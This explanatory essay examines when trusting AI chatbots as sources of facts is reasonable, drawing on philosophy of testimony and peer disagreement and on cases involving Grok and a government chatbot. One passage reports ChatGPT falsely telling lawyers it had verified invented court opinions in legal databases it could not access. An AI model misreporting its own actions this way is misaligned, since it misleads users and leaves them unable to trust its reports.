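# Trust in AI as a source of facts, and how to judge its truthfulness when people disagree about the facts

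## What does it mean to trust an AI as a source of facts?

Trusting an AI as a source of facts means taking its answers as true without checking each one. The AI discussed here is the large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are built on LLMs. People have always learned most of what they know from other people, and philosophers have long argued about when that is reasonable. The same question now applies to chatbots, and it is most awkward when users disagree with one another about the facts and about whom to believe.

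In June 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI: "since 2016, has the left or right been more violent?" The reply, as The Independent quoted it, was that "data suggests right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly", with the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 and a 2019 mass shooting in El Paso as examples. Musk wrote underneath: "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media." The American public broadcaster NPR disagreed with Musk. Its story, carried by Michigan Public as *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), added in brackets that Grok's claim had been true since at least 2001.

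Two ordinary users might ask an AI the same question and get the same answer. One might call it true and the other biased, though probably neither has ever counted any attacks.

### Why nobody can check most of what they believe

Their position is not unusual. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is short and much of the evidence is open only to people with years of training. Some of it might always be beyond him. He doubted that he could ever follow the case for relativity, given his losing struggle with freshman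 calculus.

Hardwig considered an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim p, and a layperson, B, who has none. B does have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for believing p, because B knows that A has carried out the long inquiry that the question requires. Hardwig held that B's belief in p is then rational, even if B could not understand A's reasons on hearing them. His main argument is that denying this leads to an absurd conclusion. In any complex culture, people together know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever know alone. If it were irrational to believe things on someone else's authority, people would grow less rational as their culture learned more. And a person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude, untested beliefs, so always thinking for oneself is less rational than sometimes relying on experts.

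Experts also have to take facts on trust, even in their own research. Hardwig gives the example of a three-and-a-half-page physics paper with 99 authors, which reported measurements of short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment had taken about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five geographic groups, measured 300,000 interesting events and ended up with 47 that counted. One author, William Bugg, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

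Hardwig claimed that B's reasons, though good, are not evidence for p, because the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis" and counts B's good reason to believe the expert as evidence. Ordinary practice seems to support Almassi, since a patient who learns what her cardiologist thinks gains evidence about her heart. But Hardwig's other point, that B's reasons depend on A's, survives the objection and matters more for chatbots. The chain can be longer than two people, as when B trusts a family doctor's word about which cardiologist to trust, but it has to end with a person who has the actual evidence.

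A chatbot is a new link in such chains. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from Hardwig's account of dependence and adds that AI systems may increasingly get the information they pass on from other AI systems. A user who asks about political violence depends on the chatbot to convey what researchers found, on the researchers to have counted properly, and on whoever first recorded the attacks.

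Hardwig said that a layperson who doubts an expert's answer can raise objections but should leave it to the experts to judge whether they are any good. He allowed one important exception. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer on the ground that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from the field. Such personal attacks matter less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments directly and will detect a biased colleague, which a layperson can't do. This partly explains why arguments about chatbots turn so quickly to bias. Someone can complain that a chatbot is "parroting legacy media" without having looked at a single incident report. The complaint still needs its own support, which the person making it usually has to take on trust as well. When the experts themselves are divided and no ranking of them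 helps, Hardwig thought the layperson should suspend belief or else admit to choosing on grounds that are not rational.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People can depend on others without trusting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports that most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else. On Richard Holton's account, relying on something means planning on its happening, which people can do even when they have doubts. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, and are disappointed when one fails, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. Annette Baier defined trust as the kind of reliance that the other party can betray. Trust also involves leaving the other party some freedom. Someone who monitors a babysitter's every move relies on the babysitter without trusting them much.

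Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the person or system being trusted. Either can exist without the other, since people trust swindlers and ignore honest advisers. Trust can also be reasonable but misplaced, as when all the evidence favored someone who turned out to be a fraud. It is usually limited to a subject, so a person may sensibly trust a chatbot on French grammar but not on elections.

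On the usual account, a trustworthy party must be competent and willing to do what it is trusted to do. Competence applies easily to a machine. Willingness is harder to apply, and philosophers disagree about how much it involves. Some hold that trusting someone only means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, in which case one can trust a chatbot as easily as a plumber. Others say the trusted party must have goodwill or a moral commitment, which a chatbot can have only if it has motives. On their view, a chatbot that misleads a user about a date has let the user down as a broken alarm clock would, but has not betrayed them. A user who discovers that the company quietly told the chatbot to favour the company owner's opinions has better grounds for feeling betrayed, though by the company.

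Epistemic trust means relying on a source for true beliefs without checking each claim oneself. It leaves open whether a machine has motives, or whether it can "tell" anybody anything in the sense that a human witness can. Users must still decide how much to trust the system. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues say that users should ideally match their trust to how trustworthy the system is, and they describe two obstacles. Users mostly cannot see what data a model learned from or how it works. Its fluent replies, use of "I" and readiness for follow-up questions also make it feel as though someone on the other side understands.

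### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Trustworthiness about facts includes truthfulness, honesty and calibration. A truthful speaker says only what is true, whatever they believe. An honest speaker says only what they believe, which may be false. A calibrated speaker is right about as often as their stated confidence implies.

In March 2023 a co-author of the paper just mentioned asked Google Search and ChatGPT when the Mona Lisa was painted. Google's snippet gave 1503, which is correct, and ChatGPT gave 1802. Suppose a museum guide misremembers the date and tells visitors 1802. The guide is honest but says something false. A second guide also believes it was 1802 but says 1503 to embarrass a visitor. This guide tells the truth by accident while trying to deceive.

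Calibration is different from both honesty and accuracy. A guide who gives a hundred dates, says "I'm about 70% sure" each time and gets seventy right is perfectly calibrated, even though thirty of the dates are wrong. If the same guide had felt certain of every date and said so, the guide would have been just as honest and accurate but badly calibrated, and visitors would have had no warning that any of the dates were wrong.

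Honesty is the hardest of these to apply to an LLM because it presupposes that the system has beliefs to report, which philosophers dispute. Truthfulness can be judged just by comparing a sentence with the world, but a source can avoid saying anything false by never answering. *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, The Decoder's summary of an analysis by the newspaper, reports that the May 2025 version of Grok replied to the question about political violence that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". That reply avoids falsehood but is of little use to the person asking. The comparison also depends on people agreeing about what the world is like.

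### What people disagree about when they disagree about an answer

The quarrel over Grok's reply looks like a factual disagreement about which side has committed more violence since 2016. Some disagreements are that simple, because one person hasn't seen the figures or has misread them, and checking the table settles the matter.

Often both users have seen the same records but disagree about what they show. A Grok response quoted by Gizmodo attributed the difficulty to "varying definitions of violence". The totals depend on whether one counts incidents or deaths, whether a riot with hundreds of participants is one incident, and when a killer's motive counts as political. One side could be responsible for more incidents and the other for more deaths, so both users could quote a true figure. In principle, they can resolve this kind of disagreement by stating their definitions and recounting.

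The most stubborn disagreement is about which sources are credible. When another user pressed Grok, it replied again, citing a study in the journal PNAS and data from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and gave figures of 267 right-wing incidents and 91 deaths. That is strong support to someone who accepts those sources, but only more slanted evidence to someone who thinks researchers and think tanks share the newspapers' bias. Harrison Dupré reports in *Why Elon Musk Is Furious and Publicly Raging* that Musk also took offence when Grok named The Atlantic and the BBC as credible news sources. Philosophers call it deep disagreement when people differ in this way about what counts as evidence or as a good source.

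Musk's post about political violence mixes the levels. "Objectively false" is a claim about the fact, but the reason he gave concerns sources. That reason is weak as it stands because, as Gold points out in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*, Grok had cited data from government bodies such as the Department of Homeland Security, which is not part of the legacy media. To support the charge, Musk would have had to show that the government's numbers were also wrong or that they came from the press.

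Two people could both trust official sources and still disagree about which official to believe. In September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that, by its own description, draws on "official government sources". According to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), Associated Press reporters asked the chatbot about fraud in the 2020 election, and it answered that official federal sources show no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. President Trump, who heads the same government, has repeatedly and falsely claimed that the election was stolen.

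### How a language model arrives at an answer

People's judgements about which sources to trust enter an LLM's answer at several points. Developers first collect a huge body of text, including books, articles, Wikipedia entries and forums, and train the model to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal weights according to how far off each prediction is. The weights end up storing a great deal of information, but not as a list of claims with their sources attached, and that information depends on which texts were collected and which were left out. Developers then have people rate or compare sample answers and train the model towards the ones that score well, so its answers also reflect the raters' idea of a good answer and the company's guidelines for rating. The operator of a chatbot adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, that go to the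 model with every question. If the chatbot can search the web, a search system picks the pages the model uses to compose its reply, and its ranking reflects another judgement about which sources are worth reading.

An AI's answer is partly a report of what many people have written. Robin Hill, a lecturer in computer science, says in Communications of the ACM that this is useful information in itself, depending on how coherent and diverse those people are. Hill adds that hand-coding or restricted input may dilute that information.

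Musk tried to change Grok at more than one of these points. For the training text, he promised to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and asked X users to send in "divisive facts". The system prompt was quicker to change. In early July 2025 xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as LAist quotes from the NPR story. The New York Times reran old versions of the prompt, and The Decoder reports that Grok now answered the question about political violence by saying that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents", although the facts about attacks since 2016 had not changed. But Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, which suggests that a few lines of instruction only partly override what a model has learned in training.

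*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day after America.gov opened, some people who asked it who had won in 2020 got Joe Biden's electoral votes and others got a refusal, a difference Lotz found by comparing notes with colleagues. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered several innocent explanations. The service runs on two different models, it may reuse stored answers for up to two hours, and a model's output is partly random, so it may either answer or refuse a question that is borderline "too political". Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation for evaluating AI, agreed that it could be chance but thought the guardrails might also be pushing answers towards what the president or his party wants. The experts could not say which explanation was right without knowing how the government had configured the service.

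## Does an AI's answer count as testimony?

In philosophy, testimony is any telling that gives someone a reason to believe something, and most of it is everyday. A review of the philosopher Richard Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Sang-Hee, who tells someone that the store closes early tonight. The listener believes her and changes plans without looking up the store's hours. Philosophers disagree about why her word is a good enough reason to believe her, and their answers have different consequences for a chatbot that produces the same sentence.

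### Why someone's word is a reason to believe

On assurance views, the listener has a reason to believe Sang-Hee because she has given her word. Hinchman (2005) argued in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that telling someone something means inviting their trust, and that the listener gets a reason to believe just by understanding the invitation. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran similarly distinguished believing a speaker from believing a statement. A listener who only saw Sang-Hee locking up the store would have evidence that it was closing. If she tells them it is closing, she also vouches for that claim, and they can hold her to account if she is wrong.

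On reliabilist views, Sang-Hee's word about a store's hours is a reason to believe her because people in her position are usually right about such things. Suppose a stranger overhears her telling a listener the hours. She has promised the stranger nothing, yet the stranger learns as much about the store as the listener does. This seems to favour reliabilism as an account of what it is reasonable to believe. But if she is wrong, she has let down only the listener, and reliability alone doesn't explain why.

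Philosophers also disagree about how much a listener has to know about the speaker. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) compares a friend with a long record of telling the truth to a new neighbour, when both say that the main road is closed. Reductionists think the listener needs positive reasons to consider the neighbour reliable, while anti-reductionists think the listener may believe the neighbour unless there is a reason not to. Tyler Burge, an anti-reductionist, holds that people may generally accept what they can understand, because intelligible speech indicates a rational source and rational sources tend to say what is true. Heersmink and colleagues point out that a chatbot's mistakes are as intelligible as its correct answers. They think reductionism does only slightly better, because users can easily mistake fluency and confidence for reasons to consider a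 chatbot reliable.

A chatbot can't care about losing its reputation, and nobody can make it pay damages. On an assurance view, its answer therefore can't give the kind of reason that Sang-Hee gives, unless a person or company vouches for it. On a reliabilist view, its answer is a reason to believe if the chatbot is accurate. The lack of liability matters only indirectly, because fear of embarrassment or a lawsuit helps keep human speakers accurate, and something else has to keep the chatbot accurate.

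*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on human text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". Human testimony supports the accuracy of the model's answers only if the corrections people made to fit the facts survive the selection of texts and the training. The paper predicts that training will preserve general patterns in what people write more consistently than who made a claim, where it came from or what later undermined it.

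### Is anyone testifying?

The most demanding position is that AI output is not testimony because a machine can't take responsibility for it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue for this in *The Testimony Gap* from two premises. The first is the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. The second is the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, on which a speaker who asserts something commits to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run, so the child can't really mean it. If asserting something requires being responsible for it, and machines can't be responsible for what they do, then machines can't assert anything and so can't testify. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output justifies belief only where one or more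 people accept responsibility for it.

That conclusion seems too strong. Nobody vouches for a paw print, but it is a good reason to believe that a dog has been in the garden. The argument does show that a chatbot can't give the kind of reason that comes from someone's word, but its answer might still be evidence in the way a paw print is.

Some philosophers who deny that machines testify still allow that people can learn facts from them. Elizabeth Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls the output of ChatGPT and phone assistants fake testimony, because it mimics an intentional act of communication without being one. She had earlier said the same of automated station announcements, but added that a traveller who learns that no human is speaking still has the same basis for believing the announcements. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that asserting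 requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker, but allows that systems without this ability can pass on knowledge in a different way.

*AI assertion* sets requirements that a machine might one day meet. To assert something, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and those who deal with it must be able to penalize it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. The second brings back the problem of reputation, because users can abandon a chatbot that misleads them, but that looks more like a penalty for the company than for the chatbot.

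In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) argues that standard theories of testimony exclude machines because they assume a human speaker. They require someone who has intentions, whom others can assess as rational and responsible, and whom others can trust in the full sense. Freiman grants that chatbots meet none of these requirements and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". It covers output that an AI generates and delivers to a user with no other human directly involved, that states or implies a proposition, and that seems to the user much like being told something by a person. A text message from Freiman's brother doesn't qualify when a phone reads it aloud, because the brother wrote it. A virtual assistant's report of the number of Covid vaccine doses, which it has looked up, does qualify, because no human thought of that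 particular sentence.

Freiman argues that testimony doesn't always require an intention to tell anyone anything, citing Sylvia Plath's diaries, which readers learn from although she may never have meant them to. The comparison is limited, because Plath at least meant what she wrote. Freiman's definition is also too permissive about what counts as knowledge. Under it, a person gains knowledge from AI-testimony if the answer meets these conditions and is true, even if the system is unreliable. A chatbot that guessed the right year for the Mona Lisa would count as providing knowledge. In *Can Machines Testify?*, Cummins (2026) goes further and argues that the demand for a human testifier reflects intuitive bias rather than a requirement of testimony itself.

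Heersmink and colleagues treat LLMs as instruments. They put beliefs based on an LLM's output in the same broad class as beliefs based on a thermometer reading. Someone who reads a thermometer considers only whether it works, not whether it is sincere. They say an LLM is at most a "surrogate expert", a tool that can't testify but can direct people to what real experts have said. They worry that an LLM's conversational form leads users to judge a statistical calculation by the standards for testimony.

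If we treat an LLM as an instrument, we can usefully ask how often it is right about a given kind of thing. But it is an odd instrument, because its answers depend on the texts it learned from, the wording of the question and the operator's instructions, whereas a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. Heersmink and colleagues also note that for most instruments, some expert can confirm that the device works properly. Nobody can yet do that for the full range of an LLM's answers.

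Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help anyone decide what to believe. Such categories can also leave out interesting cases. Bell imagines a student who has several LLMs each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the best one. The professor sees that an LLM wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Freiman's definition may not cover this case, because the student chose the essay and so a human was arguably directly involved.

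Bell's alternative is to model an AI as a human testifier without claiming that it is one. Suppose two chatbots disagree and a user wants to know which to rely on. With human experts, the user would look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree. Bell adapts the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of scientific analogies to say when such a lesson carries over:

- The AI has observable features like the human's.
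- In the human case, those features are what make the expert worth relying on.
- No known difference between humans and AIs breaks that connection.

Chatbots have track records and biases of a sort, and Bell thinks their lack of beliefs and sincerity makes no difference to this question. The method suits questions about the role an AI plays, but not questions about its internal workings, such as what training it needs before its answers can justify belief.

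This seems the most practical of the proposals, though most of the difficulty lies in the condition about differences. Agreement among ten doctors who examine a patient separately is strong evidence. Ten chatbots' agreement is weaker evidence if they learned from much the same web pages, and Bell's list of differences between humans and AIs includes training data.

### Why the usual checks work badly on chatbots

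Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, goes through such differences one by one. Magnus thinks that, for the user, reading a chatbot's answer is like reading a claim on a random website, and asks whether the usual ways of telling good claims from bad ones still work. Even someone who knew every detail of how LLMs work couldn't tell how likely a given answer is to be true. A single accuracy figure isn't enough either, because accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and companies keep changing their systems.

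People believe sources with an established reputation more readily than shady ones. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models what people write and has no independent connection to the world. Its output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, produced without concern for whether it is true. Magnus considers an objection based on Othello-GPT, a model that learned only from records of the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's representation of a game would be part of its model of everything else people write, where Shakespeare's *Othello* might interfere with it.

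This is the least convincing part of the case. A source can earn a reputation through its results, whatever goes on inside it. Heersmink and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, already did better than most human test-takers on legal and medical exams. Othello-GPT suggests that a system can learn about more than words from a written record. Magnus has a better example. Two lawyers cited court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT to confirm that the opinions existed, it said it had looked them up in legal databases, which it couldn't access. So a chatbot's account of its own reliability may be very weak evidence.

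Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to pick up the content of a field as they learn its language. An LLM learns to reproduce the language directly, so it can write like a physicist even when the physics is wrong.

An answer can be implausible enough to reject without further checking. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can reject that answer because two of the three names don't match. Plausibility is less helpful in deciding whether to accept an answer. A person who makes a plausible claim usually indicates whether it is a guess, but Magnus says that a chatbot's expressions of confidence are set independently of its claims. This objection would not apply to a chatbot whose stated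 confidence matched its accuracy.

**Track record.** People often test a source on things they know and then trust it on things they don't. This works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the tester's did. Magnus found that a 2023 version of ChatGPT could answer well about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, and then terribly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which appears in only a handful of papers. Asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information, but asked after a discussion of inductive risk, it produced several paragraphs. Newer systems may well get this example right, but users can still best check a chatbot on familiar topics. Its training is likely to have covered those topics best too, so its knowledge may end close to where theirs does.

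Checking a chatbot's answer by asking it again, or by asking another chatbot, is little better than asking once. Comparing the answer with traditional sources works, but Magnus wonders why anyone who does that would consult the chatbot at all. Comparing sources also takes time, and people who want a quick answer from a chatbot will often skip it.

Magnus admits that this doesn't prove chatbots untrustworthy, since other methods may exist and people can combine the ones they have. Adapting advice from the sociologist Harry Collins, Magnus recommends not trusting a chatbot without a reason that one can explain clearly. Good results on recent tests with similar questions could be such a reason. Magnus is right that these results go out of date and don't transfer from one chatbot to another, but that is an argument for testing often and by topic.

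### Chatbots that cite their sources

Magnus says that proper citation requires looking things up in records, and a chatbot with a search tool can do that. In 2023 Heersmink and colleagues asked two chatbots who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Both correctly answered Marie Curie, but only Google's Bard (now Gemini) gave a reference, to a Wikipedia list. With a link, a user can again consider the source's reputation and compare the answer with what the source says. As for Magnus's question of why anyone would consult the chatbot, one reason is that it can find the relevant pages faster than the user could.

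This helps only if each step is sound. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) describes the steps as a chain from the question to the chatbot's claim, the citation, the evidence in the source and finally the check. The citation can be invented. When Heersmink and colleagues asked for an essay with references, Bard listed a book by "Sutton" and "Levy", apparently the names of two real scholars who had never published together. A user could discover this by looking for the book. It is harder to notice that a real page doesn't support the claim, because the user has to read it. Even someone who reads every cited page won't learn what the chatbot left out.

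Citations also change whose word the user is taking. A researcher who publishes a count of political attacks vouches for the count, but not for a chatbot's summary of it. A citation can't make the user trust the researcher, but it does let the user object to the source, as Musk did with the sources Grok named.

### Who answers for a false answer

Suppose a museum employee tells a visitor that the museum is open on Mondays, and the visitor arrives on Monday to find it closed. The visitor can reasonably expect an apology. If a chatbot gave the same answer, on the instrument view the visitor has used a faulty product, or used a good one carelessly. On an assurance view, the chatbot hasn't wronged the visitor, but the company may have, if it invited users to rely on the chatbot's answers. A company that tells users to check every answer can more plausibly deny that it gave any assurance.

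*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating the chatbot as the company's proxy doesn't settle who is responsible for what it says. Speech creates commitments to a particular listener, and the paper finds that responsibility for them seems to belong best to the chatbot itself. The options are then to conclude that chatbots don't really speak or to broaden the notion of responsibility to include them. Freiman would trace responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system. But so many people contribute to an answer that it is hard to say who is to blame for a false one, and Freiman leaves open how they should share responsibility.

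Responsibility is clearer when a person passes the answer on. The judge in the case of the invented court opinions fined the lawyers $5,000, and they couldn't shift the blame to ChatGPT. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) defends a similar rule for everyday writing. It argues that people who make a claim in public should stake some of their reputation on it and be ready to answer questions about it, and that they can't excuse a mistake by saying an LLM wrote the text.

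Whether an answer counts as testimony is less clear when an institution runs the chatbot under its own name. If the America.gov chatbot speaks for the US government, the government contradicted its own president about the 2020 election. If the chatbot is only a tool for searching official sources, the government may have asserted nothing new, and a citizen whom it misinforms can complain that the service was faulty but not that the government broke its word.

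## What should you believe when an AI contradicts you?

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes five friends who agree to add a 20% tip to their dinner bill and split it evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. These two have done this many times and usually agree, and when they differ, each is right about half the time. Neither is tired or drunk, and neither feels unusually sure tonight. Christensen thinks the one who got $43 should now consider $45 about equally likely. The same advice seems to apply if the $45 came from a chatbot with the same record at sums.

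The friend is an epistemic peer, someone as likely as you to be right about the question. According to conciliationism, you should move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees with you. On the steadfast view, you may keep your own opinion. Almost everyone agrees about the restaurant bill, so the dispute is mostly about whether harder questions work the same way.

### The case for moving

When someone disagrees with you, it is hard to justify keeping your belief unchanged by saying that you are both being reasonable. Christensen gives the example of two doctors who examine the same patient and read the same records. One is 65% confident in theory A and the other 35%, because the first cares more about simplicity and the second about fit with the data. If theory A is right, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. The first doctor can hardly admit that the colleague's figure is just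 as well supported and still order the treatment.

When another person's answer differs from yours, that is a sign that they have made a mistake, but it is equally a sign that you have. If two watches of the same make and age show 4:10 and 4:20, the owner of the first has no reason to trust it more just because they are wearing it.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view, a form of conciliationism on which a peer's conclusion counts as much as one's own. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements that friend should expect to have been right about 70 times, and could conclude that they are the better judge. Elga calls it absurd to draw that conclusion from the disagreements alone, even if it is true.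 By the same argument, disagreeing with a chatbot a hundred times without looking anything up gives someone no evidence that the chatbot is unreliable.

### The case for holding firm

The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial question, since intelligent, informed people disagree about all such questions. Elga denies that it requires this. Thomas Kelly, one of the view's main critics, thinks people are probably too confident about politics and philosophy anyway, so he objects to the view on other grounds.

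Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argued that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence, a peer's disagreement does not in itself make their belief less reasonable. He later gave up that strong claim but still rejected equal weight. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he imagines two people with the same evidence, which makes a hypothesis unlikely. One reads it correctly and has a credence of 0.2, and the other misreads it and has 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, whatever the evidence supports. The problem is worse if both misread the evidence in the same direction. Suppose it supports a credence of 0.3, but they start at 0.7 and 0.9. On that view, they become reasonable once they compare notes and settle on 0.8, although neither had good grounds for their original credence.

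On Kelly's total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and how your peers have responded to it. In his example, a mathematician finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues one at a time, and each wrongly calls it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident with each verdict, but after the first one the proof itself is still strong evidence.

People who have misread the evidence can feel just as sure as people who have read it correctly. Kelly accepts this but denies that bad reasoning therefore justifies its conclusions as well as good reasoning does. In reply, *More hope for conciliationism* argues that if evidence of your own fallibility should affect your beliefs about the world, the conciliatory view probably follows. It leaves open whether such evidence should affect them.

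These views lead to the same conclusion in many conversations with chatbots. Kelly agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers disagree and nobody can see inside them, you should trust both equally. He says the same about a person whose reasons you don't know. A user who half remembers a date and gets a different one from a chatbot, with no explanation, is in much the same position. The views differ when the user has the evidence at hand, such as a full list of political attacks since 2016, and has counted correctly where the chatbot hasn't. On Kelly's view, the correct count itself gives the user a reason to keep their answer. Christensen and Elga would look for a reason that doesn't assume the count is correct, such as having counted three times.

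### Does conciliationism defeat itself?

Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that philosophers disagree about, so conciliationists should become less confident in it when they meet equally able opponents. According to Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, this persuaded Elga himself in 2010 that conciliatory views should be given up, at least in their unrestricted form. Elga's analogy was a consumer magazine that tells readers to buy only toaster X and also to follow only the advice of a rival magazine, which recommends only toaster Y. Readers can't do both, and a rule for forming beliefs has the same defect if it sometimes tells people to adopt a competing rule.

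Elga's remedy was a partly conciliatory view, which applies to disagreements about everything except itself. This restores consistency, but the exception needs some justification beyond avoiding inconsistency. Other philosophers try to keep the rule general. Bogardus (2009) replies to the charge of inconsistency by distinguishing between knowledge gained from reports and knowledge gained by direct acquaintance. One can also accept that conciliationists can't always consistently believe their own view, but deny that this makes it false.

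Gausselin argues that such replies don't help with a related problem. Tom considers Jimmy his peer at judging both a philosophical question and their abilities. They disagree about the question, so Tom moves towards Jimmy's opinion. Then Jimmy says that he isn't Tom's equal and that Tom should ignore him. If Tom gives weight to that too, he loses his reason for having moved.

A user is in Tom's position whenever a chatbot gives an answer and adds that it is often wrong. The user can resolve this problem by judging the chatbot's reliability from test results instead of from what it says about itself. The self-undermining objection also doesn't change the answer in the restaurant bill case, where critics of conciliationism agree with its defenders. Checking a fact with a chatbot is usually more like splitting a bill than settling a dispute in philosophy.

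### Don't demote the AI just for disagreeing

A conciliationist still has to decide who counts as a peer. Under Christensen's independence requirement, people should explain a disagreement without using their own reasoning about the disputed matter. Someone who calculates the share as $43 can't conclude that a friend is bad at sums just because the friend said $45. If that person's own error would explain the disagreement as well as the friend's would, they should move toward the friend's answer.

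This still leaves plenty of reasons to discount an opinion. Parents tend to overrate their children, so you can discount a friend's certainty that her son is the best violinist in the school. Elga adds that the circumstances of the disagreement can also be a reason. If a friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day was hot, that counts against the friend's answer, whatever it was.

Musk's complaint about Grok fails this test if he called it unreliable only because it said the right had been more violent. A user who distrusts Grok because xAI told it to treat media viewpoints as biased has an independent reason, since that instruction would be worrying whichever side Grok blamed. Some philosophers and statisticians, however, think a source's claims can be evidence about its reliability, which matters a great deal when people start out trusting different sources.

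Absurd answers seem to be an exception. If the friend says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, the diner doesn't need to give both answers equal weight. Elga's explanation is that, before doing the sum, the diner would have expected to be right in about half of ordinary disagreements, but much more often when the friend's answer looked insane. But if each finds the other's answer insane, and each has had to back down in about half of such cases before, they are peers again. In political arguments, both sides often find the other's answer absurd, so its seeming absurd is poor evidence that it's wrong.

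Being very sure beforehand isn't enough reason to dismiss a disagreement either. In Christensen's lottery case, each of a million tickets carries three numbers, and their sum is the ticket's entry. You add up the numbers on a friend's ticket, see that the total doesn't match the winning number, and are almost certain that the ticket lost. Your friend then adds them up and says that she has won. Unless she is joking, you should now be much less confident, because your confidence depended partly on a sum that either of you could have got wrong.

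### How far to move

For yes-or-no questions, a simple formula gives the answer. Suppose the user is right with probability r and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The user is right and the AI wrong with probability r(1 − a). The AI is right and the user wrong with probability a(1 − r). The user's chance of being right, given the disagreement, is the first of these as a share of both:

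P(user is right, given disagreement) = r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

If both are right 80% of the time, the chance that the user is right is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 0.5, which matches the equal weight view. If the user is right 80% of the time and the AI 95%, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 0.17. The user started out 80% confident and should now think that the AI is probably right. Whether the AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons altogether is a separate question, about authority.

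Odds are often easier to work with. A user who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and an AI that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 in favor of the AI.

The result depends heavily on the question. Christensen gives the example of vividly remembering bacon and eggs for breakfast while a friend thinks he had cereal. If he is right about his own breakfast 99% of the time, and a chatbot that disagrees with him is right 95% of the time on general questions, the formula still gives a probability of about 0.84 that he is right. But the chatbot can only guess at his breakfast, so its accuracy on this question should be set far below 95%, which raises the probability that he is right.

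When the AI and the user tend to make the same errors, the less accurate of the two is even more likely to be wrong when they disagree. Suppose the AI gets a yes-or-no question wrong only when the user does too. They then give the same wrong answer, so whenever they disagree, the AI is right. A user who has picked up the same popular misconceptions that are in the AI's training text should expect something like this.

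### Can an AI be a peer?

Many philosophers define a peer as someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at weighing it. A chatbot rarely fits this definition, because its training covered far more text than the user has read, and it has no access to what the user saw this morning. Under Elga's definition, which is easier to meet, a chatbot is the user's peer if the user thinks the two are equally likely to be mistaken if they disagree. This doesn't require the chatbot to have beliefs.

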